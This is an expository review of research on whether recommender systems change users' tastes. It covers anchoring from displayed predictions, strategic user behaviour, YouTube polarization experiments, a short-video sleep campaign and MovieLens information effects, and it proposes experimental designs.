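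The advice depends on the assumption that disliking one option increases support for the other. Under the mere-exposure rule, by contrast, showing everyone gag strips would produce gag fans. A randomized test could show people a weak or a strong gag strip and then measure how much they like new office strips. If the weak strip did not make them like office strips more, the urn would be a poor model of an individual's taste, though it might still describe a population. Nadkarni and colleagues give the example of restaurant reviews that influence later customers. The mix of opinions can change even though no reviewer's taste does, so the experimenter would have to measure how reviews affect the people who read them.

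Real users can often choose from a list. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024), the recommender picks only the menu, and the user chooses from it. Her probability of choosing each item is proportional to its score, which depends on her past choices, with older choices counting for less. If each choice counts for 90% as much as the one after it, her memory effectively covers about ten choices, and at 99% it covers about a hundred.

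How far the recommender can steer a user depends on how her scores for items respond to her recent choices. If an item's score grows roughly in proportion to how often she has chosen it lately, an algorithm can learn to do about as well as almost any long-run mix of items. This is much harder with other smooth relationships, and when memory is short, learning can take impractically long even to match mixes that are always achievable. Researchers need a record of people's choices from random menus to find out how many past choices help predict the next one, and whether choosing a genre more often makes people choose it more or less later.

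Common measures of success may not reveal deliberate steering. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that pushes users further in whatever direction their taste last moved. With users who follow the mere-exposure rule, it got higher ratings and recommended a more diverse mix of items than a standard recommender that picks higher-rated items more often. The mix was more diverse because the recommender led users around the space of items. When users' tastes were fixed, it did worse than the standard recommender.

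### Accurate recommendations that stop exploring

Samsun Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarizes a 2026 model in which enjoyment first rises and then falls with familiarity. A listener has to hear an unfamiliar style several times before she enjoys it, but she tires of it if she hears it too often. The recommender's only data is her engagement, which depends on both the quality of the music and her familiarity with it. Low engagement can therefore mean that a style is bad or that she has not heard enough of it yet.

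Knight describes two ways a recommender can go wrong. One recommender accounts for familiarity but measures results over too short a period. Knight argues that platforms usually run their tests for weeks or months, whereas people can take years to develop a taste for a genre. The other recommender treats engagement as a fixed measure of quality and does not account for its own influence. It stops showing a new style after a few poor responses, so it never collects the data that could correct its mistake. Its predictions can be very accurate as long as it keeps making the same recommendations.

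Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that this second recommender's exploration rate eventually drops to zero. The recommender can also get stuck in a pattern that Knight calls straddling. For example, suppose a listener always rates a mediocre album 5. She would rate a great album 8 if she had not heard it for a while, but she rates it 5 because the system plays it so often. The system then rates the two albums as equally good and alternates between them, so the great album never goes unplayed long enough for her to rate it 8.

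In this model, moderate prediction errors raise satisfaction because they occasionally introduce the listener to an unfamiliar style, which she may come to like, and give her a break from her favourites. Too much error lowers satisfaction again because the recommendations no longer reflect what she likes. Knight checked the mathematical results with 1,000 simulated trials, without human participants.

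The case for error assumes that people both warm to unfamiliar styles and tire of favourites. If they never warm to unfamiliar styles, errors help only by giving them a break from favourites, and a planned rotation could do that with fewer bad recommendations. If new styles do grow on people, scattered errors may still be too rare for this to happen. With five genres and the settings in the comics experiment, epsilon-greedy shows each genre other than the current leader in 2% of rounds. A reader who needed five encounters to appreciate one of these genres would wait about 250 rounds on average, and might have forgotten the first encounter by then. A block of several strips from one unfamiliar genre could work better.

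To test the model, a music service could randomly assign listeners to hear 0, 5, 20 or 80 songs from an unfamiliar genre over six months, followed by a month without it. Listeners would rate new songs from the genre before, during and after, which would show whether liking rises, where it peaks and whether a break restores it. Steadily falling ratings at every dose would refute the predicted rise in liking, while ratings that never fell would cast doubt on the predicted decline. Knight's main illustration is a thought experiment in which an algorithm in 1978 drops hip-hop because early listeners do not yet know how to enjoy it. The experiment could not recreate that history, but six months would be long enough to look for the early gains in liking.

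### Simulated feedback loops and simulated users

Other simulations follow the whole feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and the behaviour trains the next recommendations. Lankireddy and colleagues describe a 2021 news model by Rossi and colleagues in which opinions lie between two opposing positions. In that model, less randomness makes the recommendations more effective and the opinions more polarized. In another 2021 model, by Kalimeris and colleagues, users drift towards whatever the system recommends, and engagement rises while the diversity of preferences falls. Both models include the assumption that people move towards what is recommended to them, so neither can show that this happens.

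Recommendations can also become less diverse when tastes stay fixed. Dean and Morgenstern cite a 2018 simulation by Chaney and colleagues in which users have limited knowledge of what they would enjoy, and recommendations become more alike. Falling diversity on a real platform is therefore weak evidence that users' tastes have changed. Curmei and colleagues point out that audits of deployed systems have not found the strong extremism that many models predict.

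Curmei and colleagues repeated their simulations with a recommender that knew users' preferences exactly, and found the same broad patterns as with one that had to estimate them. The patterns therefore came mainly from the rule for how tastes change, which the researchers had written themselves. Simulating more users would make the averages more precise but would not show whether real people follow the rule.

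Some researchers now use language models as simulated users, giving each a profile and a memory of earlier recommendations. This avoids a hand-written formula for taste, and it can be a cheap way to find faults in an experiment before recruiting anyone. But a language model's responses depend on its training text and its instructions. If a simulated reader complains of boredom after ten family strips, she may do so because people often write about getting bored with repetition, or because her profile describes her as impatient. In either case, we don't learn how much a real reader's enjoyment would fall, or whether it would recover in a minute or a month.

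A simulated user can also match people's average ratings but respond differently to repetition. A fair test would give real and simulated readers the same randomly assigned sequences of comic strips, then compare how their ratings of new strips change immediately and a week later. Researchers should record the simulation's predictions before seeing the human results, and include sequences unlike any they used to tune it. If the simulation passed, they would still need to check it against new human data before relying on it for much longer periods or other kinds of content.

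## Experiments and panel studies with other recommenders

Few experiments with bandits have collected the human data needed to test a model of changing taste. Researchers have, however, studied people using other recommenders, including a news feed, a music player, an imitation of YouTube and systems that display predicted ratings. In several of these experiments, people's ratings or clicks changed, but there is little reason to think their tastes did.

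### Displayed predictions move ratings

Many sites predict how a user will rate each item, such as 4.2 out of 5 stars for a film, and show the user that prediction. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues tested whether these predictions influence the ratings users then give. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, they ran three experiments to test, among other things, whether a system can make a user rate a bad film as good and whether users notice manipulated predictions. When people rated films they had already seen, their ratings moved towards the prediction shown.

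People who saw a film two years ago may not remember how much they liked it, and may take a recommender's predicted rating as a hint. Adomavicius and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In two of its three laboratory experiments, participants rated a television programme immediately after watching it. The same researchers also ran experiments in which a system predicted how each participant would rate jokes. They then raised some predictions by a star, lowered others by a star and left the rest alone, to compare each person's responses to false and accurate predictions.

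Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review this work in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. They report that moving a prediction by one star moves the average rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction, on a scale from 1 to 5. They found the effect with films, television programmes, songs and jokes, and also when the experimenters made up the predictions. Relative to the length of the scale, 0.35 stars is equivalent to 0.7 points on the 9-point scale in the comics experiment. The largest difference in a genre's average rating between the two fixed orders of 50 comics was 0.57 points, so changing a displayed prediction can move ratings at least as much as changing the order of the comics did.

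Psychologists call this kind of effect anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. In a well-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who first had to compare the answer with a higher number guessed higher.

A viewer may rate a programme a third of a star higher without having enjoyed it more. She may be unsure whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 and let the prediction decide. If she trusts the system, she may treat its prediction as evidence of the correct rating. A high prediction may also put her in a mood to enjoy the programme, so that she does like it more. Even then, her feelings about similar programmes may not have changed.

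The experiments with films that participants had already seen show that at least some of the effect comes from memory or reporting. A prediction shown years after someone watched a film cannot have changed how much they enjoyed it at the time. For new items, an experimenter could show the prediction to half of the participants before the programme and to the other half only afterwards. If the effect were much larger in the first group, predictions would probably be influencing enjoyment as well. To demonstrate a change in taste, the experimenter would also need to find higher ratings for similar programmes some days later, with no prediction shown. Adomavicius and colleagues note that researchers have done little to test whether the bias lasts for a day, a week or a month.

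In another set of experiments, raising a song's predicted rating by one star also raised the price participants were willing to pay for it, which they could set from 0 to 99 cents, by almost 20%. The effect persisted when participants had to listen to a sample of each song first. They had real money at stake, so the effect was probably not just carelessness with a rating scale. But they may still have treated the prediction as useful information about a song they had only sampled.

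In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compared seven ways of displaying recommendations and found that graphical displays biased users' later ratings less than numerical ones, although none removed the bias. A list of top recommendations without predicted ratings had no detectable effect on later ratings. The bias thus seems to come mainly from the number, so a bandit that shows a comic strip without a score should cause little anchoring. Showing the average rating from other users caused about as much bias as showing a personal prediction.

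### How anchored ratings mislead the algorithm

Most recommenders learn from ratings that their own predictions have influenced. Suppose a listener would rate a song 3 without seeing a prediction, but the system shows her a prediction of 4. If she moves 35% of the way towards the prediction, she rates the song 3.35. The system records an error of 0.65 instead of 1, so it appears more accurate than it is.

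It also corrects its mistake more slowly. Suppose the system predicts the average of her ratings so far and counts its initial guess of 4 as one rating. If $e_n$ is the error in its prediction for song $n$, then

$$e_{n+1}=\frac{n+0.35}{n+1}\,e_n$$

with anchoring, whereas without anchoring the numerator would be just $n$. After ten songs, the system would predict 3.09 from unbiased ratings but 3.23 from anchored ones. Meanwhile, the listener's ratings fall from 3.35 for the first song to 3.09 for the tenth, because the prediction that pulls them up is itself falling. An analyst could easily mistake this decline for satiation, although her taste is the same throughout.

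*Is seeing believing?* raises the concern that opinions influenced by a recommender are less useful for recommending things to other people. If a seller managed to inflate a product's predicted ratings, real customers would also rate it higher, which would help to keep the predictions high.

### Song cues and trust

In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) replaced the predicted rating with a simple prediction of "like" or "dislike". Their 30 participants had already said which songs they liked and disliked. Before each ten-second excerpt, a recommender showed its prediction, and afterwards the participant rated the excerpt from 1 to 9. Each participant used three recommenders, which were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Participants weren't told these rates, but their trust ratings tracked the recommenders'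 accuracy from the first ten songs.

A "dislike" cue lowered ratings by 0.78 points for songs that participants had already said they liked, and a "like" cue raised ratings by 0.55 points for songs they had said they disliked.

The evidence that trust strengthens the effect is weaker. The main analysis found no sign that a recommender's accuracy changed the influence of its cues. In a second analysis, Cheung and colleagues adjusted each song's ratings for its rating under the 50% recommender. "Dislike" cues then lowered ratings by 0.26 points more when they came from the 80% recommender than from the 20% one (p = 0.02), but they found no such difference for "like" cues. This result needs replication because it appeared for only one of two cues, in one of two analyses of 30 people.

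The 20% recommender was usually wrong, so its "dislike" cue meant that a song the participant liked was probably coming. If people had used the cues purely as information, this cue should have raised their expectations, and perhaps their ratings. The main analysis showed no such reversal, which suggests that the word "dislike" lowers ratings to some extent whatever people have learned about its source, much as an anchor does.

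The result also fits poorly with the operant-conditioning rule of Curmei and colleagues, in which an item that exceeds expectations increases liking. After a "dislike" cue, participants gave lower ratings to songs they liked, although these songs should have come as a pleasant surprise. The experiment shows that low expectations can lower the rating of a good song at the moment a recommender collects that rating. It does not refute the rule, which concerns later liking and bases expectations on earlier ratings.

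### Studies lasting days or weeks

For *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) gave 110 people from Southern Europe daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks. Most participants had not known or liked the genre particularly well before. The researchers varied how diverse the recommendations were, and measured participants' attitudes to the genre as well as their listening. They found that diverse recommendations made people more curious about electronic music and more open to listening to it, and weakened both their positive and negative associations with it.

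Openness is close to taste but not the same, because a listener can become willing to try techno without enjoying it more. Comparing levels of diversity measures the effect of variety within electronic music, which may differ from the effect of hearing electronic music at all. Porcaro and colleagues suggest that the effects on attitudes may be long-term, but a 12-week study cannot show whether they last a year.

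In *Exploring the Longitudinal Effects of Nudging on Users' Music Genre Exploration and Listening Preferences*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) had people use a playlist tool to explore a new genre in four sessions over six weeks. The nudge was the initial playlist, which could be closer to or further from the listener's existing taste. It influenced how personalized a playlist people chose in the second session, but this effect faded in later sessions. Over the six weeks, participants' most-played songs on Spotify also moved somewhat closer to the genre they were exploring.

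The Spotify data are valuable because they reflect what people listened to outside the experimental tool. However, participants had picked the genre themselves, and someone who chooses to explore jazz may already be developing an interest in it. Spotify's own recommendations could have reinforced that interest. The change also occurred while people were still using the tool, so the study cannot show whether they kept listening to the genre afterwards.

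Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, in *More of the Same?*, found no significant change in people's opinions of news topics over 48 hours, but they measured those opinions both times before giving the groups different feeds. They recruited 200 people, of whom 166 returned for the second session. In the first session, participants gave their opinion of 12 news topics and bookmarked at least five articles from a general feed. In the second, they answered the topic questions again and then received a new feed, in which 70% of the articles resembled their bookmarks for one group and 30% for the other. The largest average change in opinion between sessions was 0.08 points.

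However, participants answered the second set of topic questions before they saw the feed that differed between groups. Their answers therefore show that interests were stable for two days after an ordinary browsing session, but cannot show the effect of either feed. The experimenters could have tested that effect by repeating the questions two days after the second session.

The average number of clicks fell from 5.75 in the first session to 4.06 in the second when the articles were mostly unfamiliar, but only from 5.85 to 5.51 when they were mostly familiar. Kasangu and colleagues call the difference between these declines non-significant, but they report a p-value of 0.045, which is below their threshold of 0.05. A bandit that learned only from clicks would have rated the unfamiliar feed as clearly worse, even though its readers were about as satisfied with the articles they chose (4.34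 out of 5, compared with 4.15 for the familiar feed).

### Feedback that changes while taste does not

Some users deliberately change their behaviour to influence what a recommender shows them later. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe the difference with a simple model. At step $t$, a user receives an item $Z_t$ and responds with a behaviour $B_t$, such as skipping a song or pressing "like". Her immediate payoff is $U(Z_t,B_t)$. A naive user picks the behaviour with the highest immediate payoff:

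$$B_t=\arg\max_B\,U(Z_t,B).$$

A strategic user instead follows the policy $\pi$ that maximizes her expected total over all $T$ steps,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(Z_t,B_t)\right],$$

and takes into account that her behaviour now affects the items she receives later.

Suppose a listener would get 8 points of enjoyment from a silly pop song and 5 from skipping it. She believes that if she plays it, the system will put five similar songs in her next playlist, each worth 2 points less to her than the song it replaces. She would gain 3 points now by playing the song but lose 10 later, so she skips it. A bandit that treats a skip as a low reward would underestimate how much she likes the song. If she had played such songs for months before working out how the system learns, the sudden skips would look like a change in taste.

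To test whether people do this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 participants. They told half the participants that they would receive personalized recommendations at the end of the study, and the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned and then listened to more songs. The descriptions did not affect which songs the player chose, so any differences between the groups came from what people believed about the algorithm.

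Participants who read that the algorithm gave the most weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who read that it gave the most weight to listening time. The descriptions also affected how much listening time varied from song to song. The first group is very unlikely to have had stronger feelings about the music, since the descriptions were assigned at random.

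Participants who were promised recommendations behaved differently from the others on almost every measure. A description that mentions the "like" button could remind people to use it, or make them think the experimenters want them to, but a reminder alone would not explain these differences. The promise could also have made people pay closer attention, so some of the difference may not be strategic.

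In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they behave strategically on the platforms they normally use. Some ignore things they like so that they don't get too many similar recommendations, and others use private browsing or keep separate accounts for different moods. Many other participants said they do not try to influence their recommendations.

Strategic behaviour could also distort an experiment like the one with comics. A reader who is tired of family strips and realizes that her ratings determine what comes next might give one a 2 to make the algorithm move on, even if she enjoyed it enough for about a 5. A reader who sees the strips in a fixed order has no reason to do this. Random assignment does not solve the problem, because the bandit itself gives readers a motive to exaggerate. Collecting separate ratings of probe items would avoid it, provided that the algorithm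 never uses those ratings and participants know this.

### Political opinions after a session of videos

The largest of these studies measured political opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States to test the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations push viewers towards more extreme views. (They are a different team from the one that ran the comics experiment.)

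In the first three experiments, participants used a video site that looked like YouTube. They watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, for a total of up to five videos. They had to watch at least 30 seconds of each. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

Liu and colleagues took real recommendations from YouTube and altered the mix. A slanted algorithm offered three videos from the same political side as the previous video and one from the other side, while a balanced algorithm offered two from each. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the algorithms. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and again right after it. The researchers combined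 the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

Compared with the balanced algorithm, the slanted algorithm lowered the liberal share of the videos conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised it by 6 points among liberals. If people had picked at random, the difference would have been about 12 points, because the slanted algorithm offered more videos from one side. Viewing could therefore have shifted this way without any change in taste.

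Opinions moved much less. Each of the three experiments compared opinions in four groups (liberals, conservatives and two groups of moderates), and two of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The slanted algorithm shifted opinions in a conservative direction by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. Both results came from the third experiment, with 2,826 people from the polling company YouGov. The second experiment covered the same issue, the minimum wage, with 2,442 online workers and found no significant effect on opinions.

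The fourth experiment tested whether videos affect opinions more when they become increasingly extreme. Its 1,032 participants were assigned a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increase had no detectable effect on opinions, but whether the sequence was liberal or conservative did affect moderates' opinions.

That last result shows that the questions could detect persuasion. In the earlier experiments, too, moderates with the slanted algorithm ended up slightly more conservative after a conservative opening video than after a liberal one. Insensitive questions are therefore unlikely to be the only reason the algorithms showed no clear effect.

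### What a small average effect excludes

The first three experiments could reliably detect average effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. Liu and colleagues calculate that a shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. The results are strong evidence that a slanted menu does not move most viewers far in under half an hour. Many persuasion experiments are much shorter. In a review of experiments published in one leading journal over ten years, the median exposure was 101 seconds.

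A small average change can hide large changes in a few people. If 2% of viewers shifted by 0.5 and everyone else stayed the same, the average shift would be 0.01. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, political interest or use of YouTube, but they acknowledge that they could not detect a small, highly susceptible group with their samples. Opposite shifts could also cancel out, and comparing the spread of opinions under the two algorithms would help to detect them.

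Small effects might also accumulate over many sessions. Suppose each session shifts a viewer's opinion by 0.01 and a fraction $r$ of her accumulated shift survives until the next one. After many sessions, the total approaches

$$\frac{0.01}{1-r}.$$

If each session shifts opinion by 0.01 and half of the accumulated shift lasts until the next session, the total over many sessions approaches only 0.02. If 95% lasts, the total approaches 0.2, which would be a substantial change in opinion. A single session can't distinguish these cases because the immediate effect is 0.01 in both.

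Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) mention in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the study, that the first two experiments included another survey about a week after the session. They did not analyse it because they had found no substantial effects immediately after the session. The algorithm significantly affected opinions only in the third experiment, which did not have this survey, so we don't know whether those effects lasted.

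Both algorithms showed people political videos, so comparing them would not reveal an effect they shared. The first two experiments included a group that watched no videos, but Liu and colleagues had planned to use it only if a major news event affected the issue. The recommendations depended on the current video, not the viewer's history, whereas a bandit can adapt to each user over time. The results also may not apply to other topics. Commenting on a later experiment on a live platform, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that changing people's exposure to different ideologies often does little, whereas changing their exposure to hostility has a measurable effect.

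The main limitation of these experiments as evidence about taste is that they measured opinions about policy. A viewer can come to like videos about guns and watch them every evening without changing her mind about gun control. One persuasive video about the minimum wage could also change her opinion without making her want to watch another. To measure taste, the experimenters could have asked participants to rate new videos on several subjects, or to choose freely among them, before and after the session.

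### Random assignment, separate measures and delay

To show that a recommender has caused a lasting change in taste, a study needs to assign recommendations at random, measure taste outside the recommender, and measure it again after a delay. The studies differ in which of these they do.

| Study | What differed between groups or items | Measure outside the recommender | Timing of the last reported measurement |
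|---|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues | Displayed prediction | None for taste | Straight after each item |
| Cheung and colleagues | "Like" or "dislike" cue | Opinions of the same songs, beforehand only | Straight after each song |
| Porcaro and colleagues | Diversity of recommendations | Attitudes to electronic music | Within a 12-week study |
| Liang and Willemsen | Initial playlist | Most-played songs on Spotify | Within six weeks of use |
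| Kasangu and colleagues | Share of familiar articles | Opinions of topics, but before the feeds differed | Straight after the second feed |
| Cen and colleagues | Beliefs about the algorithm | None for taste | End of the session |
| Liu and colleagues (videos) | Mix of recommendations | Opinions about policy | Straight after the session |

The experiments with the firmest evidence of cause and effect randomized something that lasted minutes, such as a cue or a menu of videos, and measured the response immediately. The music studies allowed enough time for tastes to develop, but their comparisons support narrower conclusions. In Liang and Willemsen's study, for example, everyone explored a genre, so comparing initial playlists can show whether the nudge worked but not whether exploring a genre caused the change in people's Spotify listening.

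A modified version of that study could test this directly. Each participant would name two unfamiliar genres she was willing to explore, and the experimenters would randomly pick one for her to explore with the tool for six weeks. They would compare how much she played each genre on Spotify, both during the six weeks and two months after she stopped using the tool. Any interest she was already developing in both genres would show in how much she played the unexplored one. To separate her own choices from Spotify's recommendations, the experimenters would count only songs she had searched for herself.

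## Field experiments on deployed recommenders

Companies that run recommenders can test them on hundreds of thousands of people at once and follow their ordinary behaviour for months. The recommender also keeps learning from each user during the test, as it does in normal use, whereas the imitation of YouTube in the political experiments did not.

This learning makes lasting changes in behaviour hard to interpret. Suppose a platform shows extra cooking videos to a random half of its users for a week, and two months later those users still watch more cooking videos than the other half. They may have come to like cooking videos more, or they may have discovered that they had always liked them. Or their tastes may have stayed the same, and the recommender may have offered them more cooking videos ever since because it recorded what they watched that week.

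### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities told viewers, in clips generally under 30 seconds long, that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the campaign as a randomized experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the campaign. Its recommender scores each video for each user and shows the videos with the highest scores. From 29 April to 6 May, between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a constant to the scores of the reminder clips for users in the campaign, which made the clips more likely to appear. The bonus ended for each user after she had received one clip. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign with 100,000 others.

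About 18% of the campaign group received a clip, compared with 2% of the control group. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the four in five people in the campaign group who never received a clip. For people who received one because of the campaign, Luo and colleagues estimate increases of 93% in late-night use and 13.5% in total use. The 93% probably overstates the increase for those people, because the average it is measured against includes the third of users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week. Everyone who received a boosted clip was using the app during those hours.

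The next table shows how long the effects lasted. The figures for the campaign week differ slightly from those above because this analysis uses one observation per user per week instead of one per day.

| Difference from control group | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 6 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.82% | +6.93% | +4.95% | +4.80% | +3.60% |
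| Total use | +2.07% | +0.86% | +0.94% | +0.85% | Not significant |

The effect on late-night use is statistically clear in every week, but the effect on total use after the campaign is less certain because it is never much more than twice its standard error.

### How the algorithm could prolong the effect

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. If it underestimates how much a user likes such videos, it shows her few of them and so collects little data that could correct the estimate. When the campaign puts a celebrity in her feed and she responds well, the recommender raises its estimate and keeps showing her related videos after the campaign ends. Her feed now suits her better, so she stays longer. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. It would correct the kind of error that persists in Knight's model, where a system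 that has stopped exploring drops a style after a few poor responses and never gets the data to correct its mistake.

Their formal model also assumes that changing the recommendations is costly, so the platform ignores small changes in its estimates. Let $\theta$ be the share of celebrity content that suits a user best, and $m_0$ the recommender's estimate of it, which is also the share it shows her. New data move the estimate to

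$$m=(1-\omega)\,m_0+\omega\,\theta,$$

where $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. The platform changes the feed only if $m$ differs from $m_0$ by more than some threshold.

Suppose the ideal share is 0.6, the recommender's estimate is 0.2, and the threshold is 0.1. With ordinary data and $\omega=0.1$, the estimate rises to 0.24, and the feed doesn't change. With data from the campaign and $\omega=0.5$, the estimate rises to 0.4, which is enough to change the feed. The model defines match quality as $1-(\theta-\lambda)^2$, where $\theta$ is the ideal share and $\lambda$ is the share shown, so quality rises from 0.84 to 0.96. The improvement lasts after the campaign because the recommender keeps the new estimate.

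### Could users have acquired the taste?

The model treats the user's ideal share, $\theta$, as fixed, so we cannot use it to tell whether the campaign changed $\theta$. Suppose instead that the recommender was right at the start, with both $\theta$ and $m_0$ at 0.2, and that seeing the clip raised $\theta$ to 0.6. The formula would again move the estimate to 0.4, and the feed would change in the same way.

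The two accounts make different predictions about the time before the campaign. If users already liked celebrity videos, they should have played an unusually large share of the few they received. Luo and colleagues don't report this comparison for the affected users, but the control group's averages give a rough idea. Control users played about 35% of the celebrity videos they received, compared with 30% of all videos. They played an even larger share of comedy videos (46%) and civic news (48%), so celebrity videos don't stand out as undersupplied. However, an average over all users could hide a group that wanted many more celebrity videos than it received.

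The main evidence for the algorithm's role is that the mix of recommended videos changed. During the campaign, celebrity videos rose from 2.03% of the feed to about 2.06%, and games rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%. The shares of anime and sports also rose, while music's share fell, even though 11 of the 28 celebrities were singers. Luo and colleagues found larger gains in categories that had been more strongly associated with celebrity content before the campaign, as would be expected if the recommender had updated its estimates of what users like.

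A change in who was using the app could produce a similar pattern. In the campaign week, the data on celebrity recommendations cover about 88% of possible user-days, presumably because people do not open the app every day. If the campaign led night-time users to open it on more days, the campaign group's average would shift towards those users' favourite categories, perhaps games and anime, even if no individual's feed had changed. The recommender also uses the time of day to score videos, so more viewing at night could change the mix. Comparing each user's feed with their own earlier feed at the same hours would help to rule out these explanations.

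Luo and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the clips worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test it, they split viewing into two parts:

$$\text{videos played}=\text{videos recommended}\times\text{share of those played}.$$

The share played rose in almost all video categories, with no significant relationship to how closely a category was associated with celebrities. If users had come to like celebrity content more, the share should have risen most for celebrity videos and related categories. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender probably became better at choosing videos within each category.

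This test would miss a change in taste that was offset by less suitable recommendations. Suppose a user plays 30 of every 100 celebrity videos she receives, and the recommender then adds 20 that suit her less well. With her old taste, she would play 4 of the extra videos, and the share she plays would fall to 28% (34 of 120). If she had come to like celebrity videos more, she might play 36 of the 120, which would keep the share at 30%. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos gained more among the videos people played (0.96%) than among those the platform recommended (0.58%), so some change on the users' side is possible.

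More fundamentally, the recommender responds to what users do. If a user comes to like celebrity videos and starts watching them to the end, the recommender will send her more. A change in recommendations could therefore be either a cause or a result of a change in taste.

Luo and colleagues also divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had received before the campaign. They expected the largest changes in the middle groups, where the recommender's predictions of what people like should be least certain. The estimates fit this pattern, with no increase in the group that had received the most, increases of 1.1% and 1.7% in the next two, and about 0.6% in the two that had received the least, but none of the other groups differed significantly from the top one. Mere exposure could also produce this pattern if, as in the odour experiment, it works best on things people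 feel neutral or mildly positive about.

Users watched as much live streaming as before, which the short-video recommender does not control. This suggests the clips probably did not make people like the platform more in general, although Luo and colleagues say they cannot fully rule this out. But a user could come to like short celebrity videos without wanting to watch live broadcasts.

The small size of the intervention makes every explanation harder to believe. Luo and colleagues note that the campaign changed at most one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations, and treat this as evidence against advertising as the explanation. Because the bonus ended after one clip, the share was about one in 3,200 over the eight days. One clip seems unlikely to give someone a lasting taste for celebrities, but it also adds very little to the data a recommender already has on someone who receives 400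 videos a day. Perhaps the clip led some users to a second celebrity video, then a third, until the recommender had enough data to change their feeds.

A shift in sleep schedules could also explain the effect, without any change in tastes or estimates. Someone who stays up an hour later than usual for a week may also get up later, and still be awake at 2 a.m. the following week. This would fit the finding that the effect on late-night use was larger and lasted longer than the effect on total use.

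### Recommendations as information

A recommendation can change what people choose just by giving them information. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* on MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films but does not stream them. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. From each group, they randomly chose one film that could appear in recommendations, one that could appear only in surveys, and one that would appear in neither.

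In the surveys, the researchers showed users films they had not seen and asked what rating they expected to give each one and how sure they were. This drew users' attention to films without recommending them. The researchers randomized films within each user, so differences between users could not distort the comparison. They followed 1,006 people for about six months.

On the study's stricter measure, users watched 1.2% of the comparable films in a control group, and making a film eligible for the surveys raised this rate by 0.2 percentage points. The cleanest estimate of what a recommendation adds comes from comparing films that the researchers selected for the surveys in the same way. Users watched 1.5% of those the site did not recommend and 2.7% of those it did.

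Recommending a film therefore did more to get people to watch it than asking about it in a survey. Some of the difference may still come from exposure. Recommended films appeared on the home page, perhaps just when users were looking for something to watch, and users could click on them for details. The survey showed only each film's title and poster, without a link to more details.

The surveys provide some evidence that users' beliefs about a film affect whether they watch it. Users were about one percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it, and about three percentage points less likely if they were very unsure of that rating than if they were very sure. On average, though, recommendations had no significant effect on expectations or uncertainty. They had an effect only when people were unsure to begin with. Among the least certain users, a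 recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved the expected rating about 0.05 stars closer to the site's prediction.

Combined with the associations above, changes of this size would increase viewing by only about 0.1 percentage points, whereas recommendations increased it by 1.2. The gap may be partly because people could report a new expectation only for films they had not yet watched, and those whose beliefs changed most had probably watched the film already. Recommendations also prompted people to look for more information, raising the share of films whose details page they opened by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%. A revised version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), concludes that information has a stronger influence than exposure, particularly on less experienced users.

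Information can change a person's choices without changing her taste. Suppose a viewer would give a certain Korean thriller 4.5 stars whenever she saw it. Judging by the poster, she expects to give it 3.5, so she plans to watch a comedy that she expects to rate 3.8. Then MovieLens predicts that she would give the thriller 4.4. If she gives this prediction twice the weight of her own guess, her new expectation is

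$$\frac{3.5+2\times4.4}{3}=4.1,$$

and she watches the thriller instead. She would have liked it just as much without the prediction.

The effect can also last. After enjoying the thriller, she may have higher expectations of similar films and watch one every month. Aridor and colleagues found evidence that watching a film gives people information about similar films, but found no such effect from a recommendation alone. Preference discovery could therefore change her viewing permanently, even if her underlying taste for thrillers stays the same.

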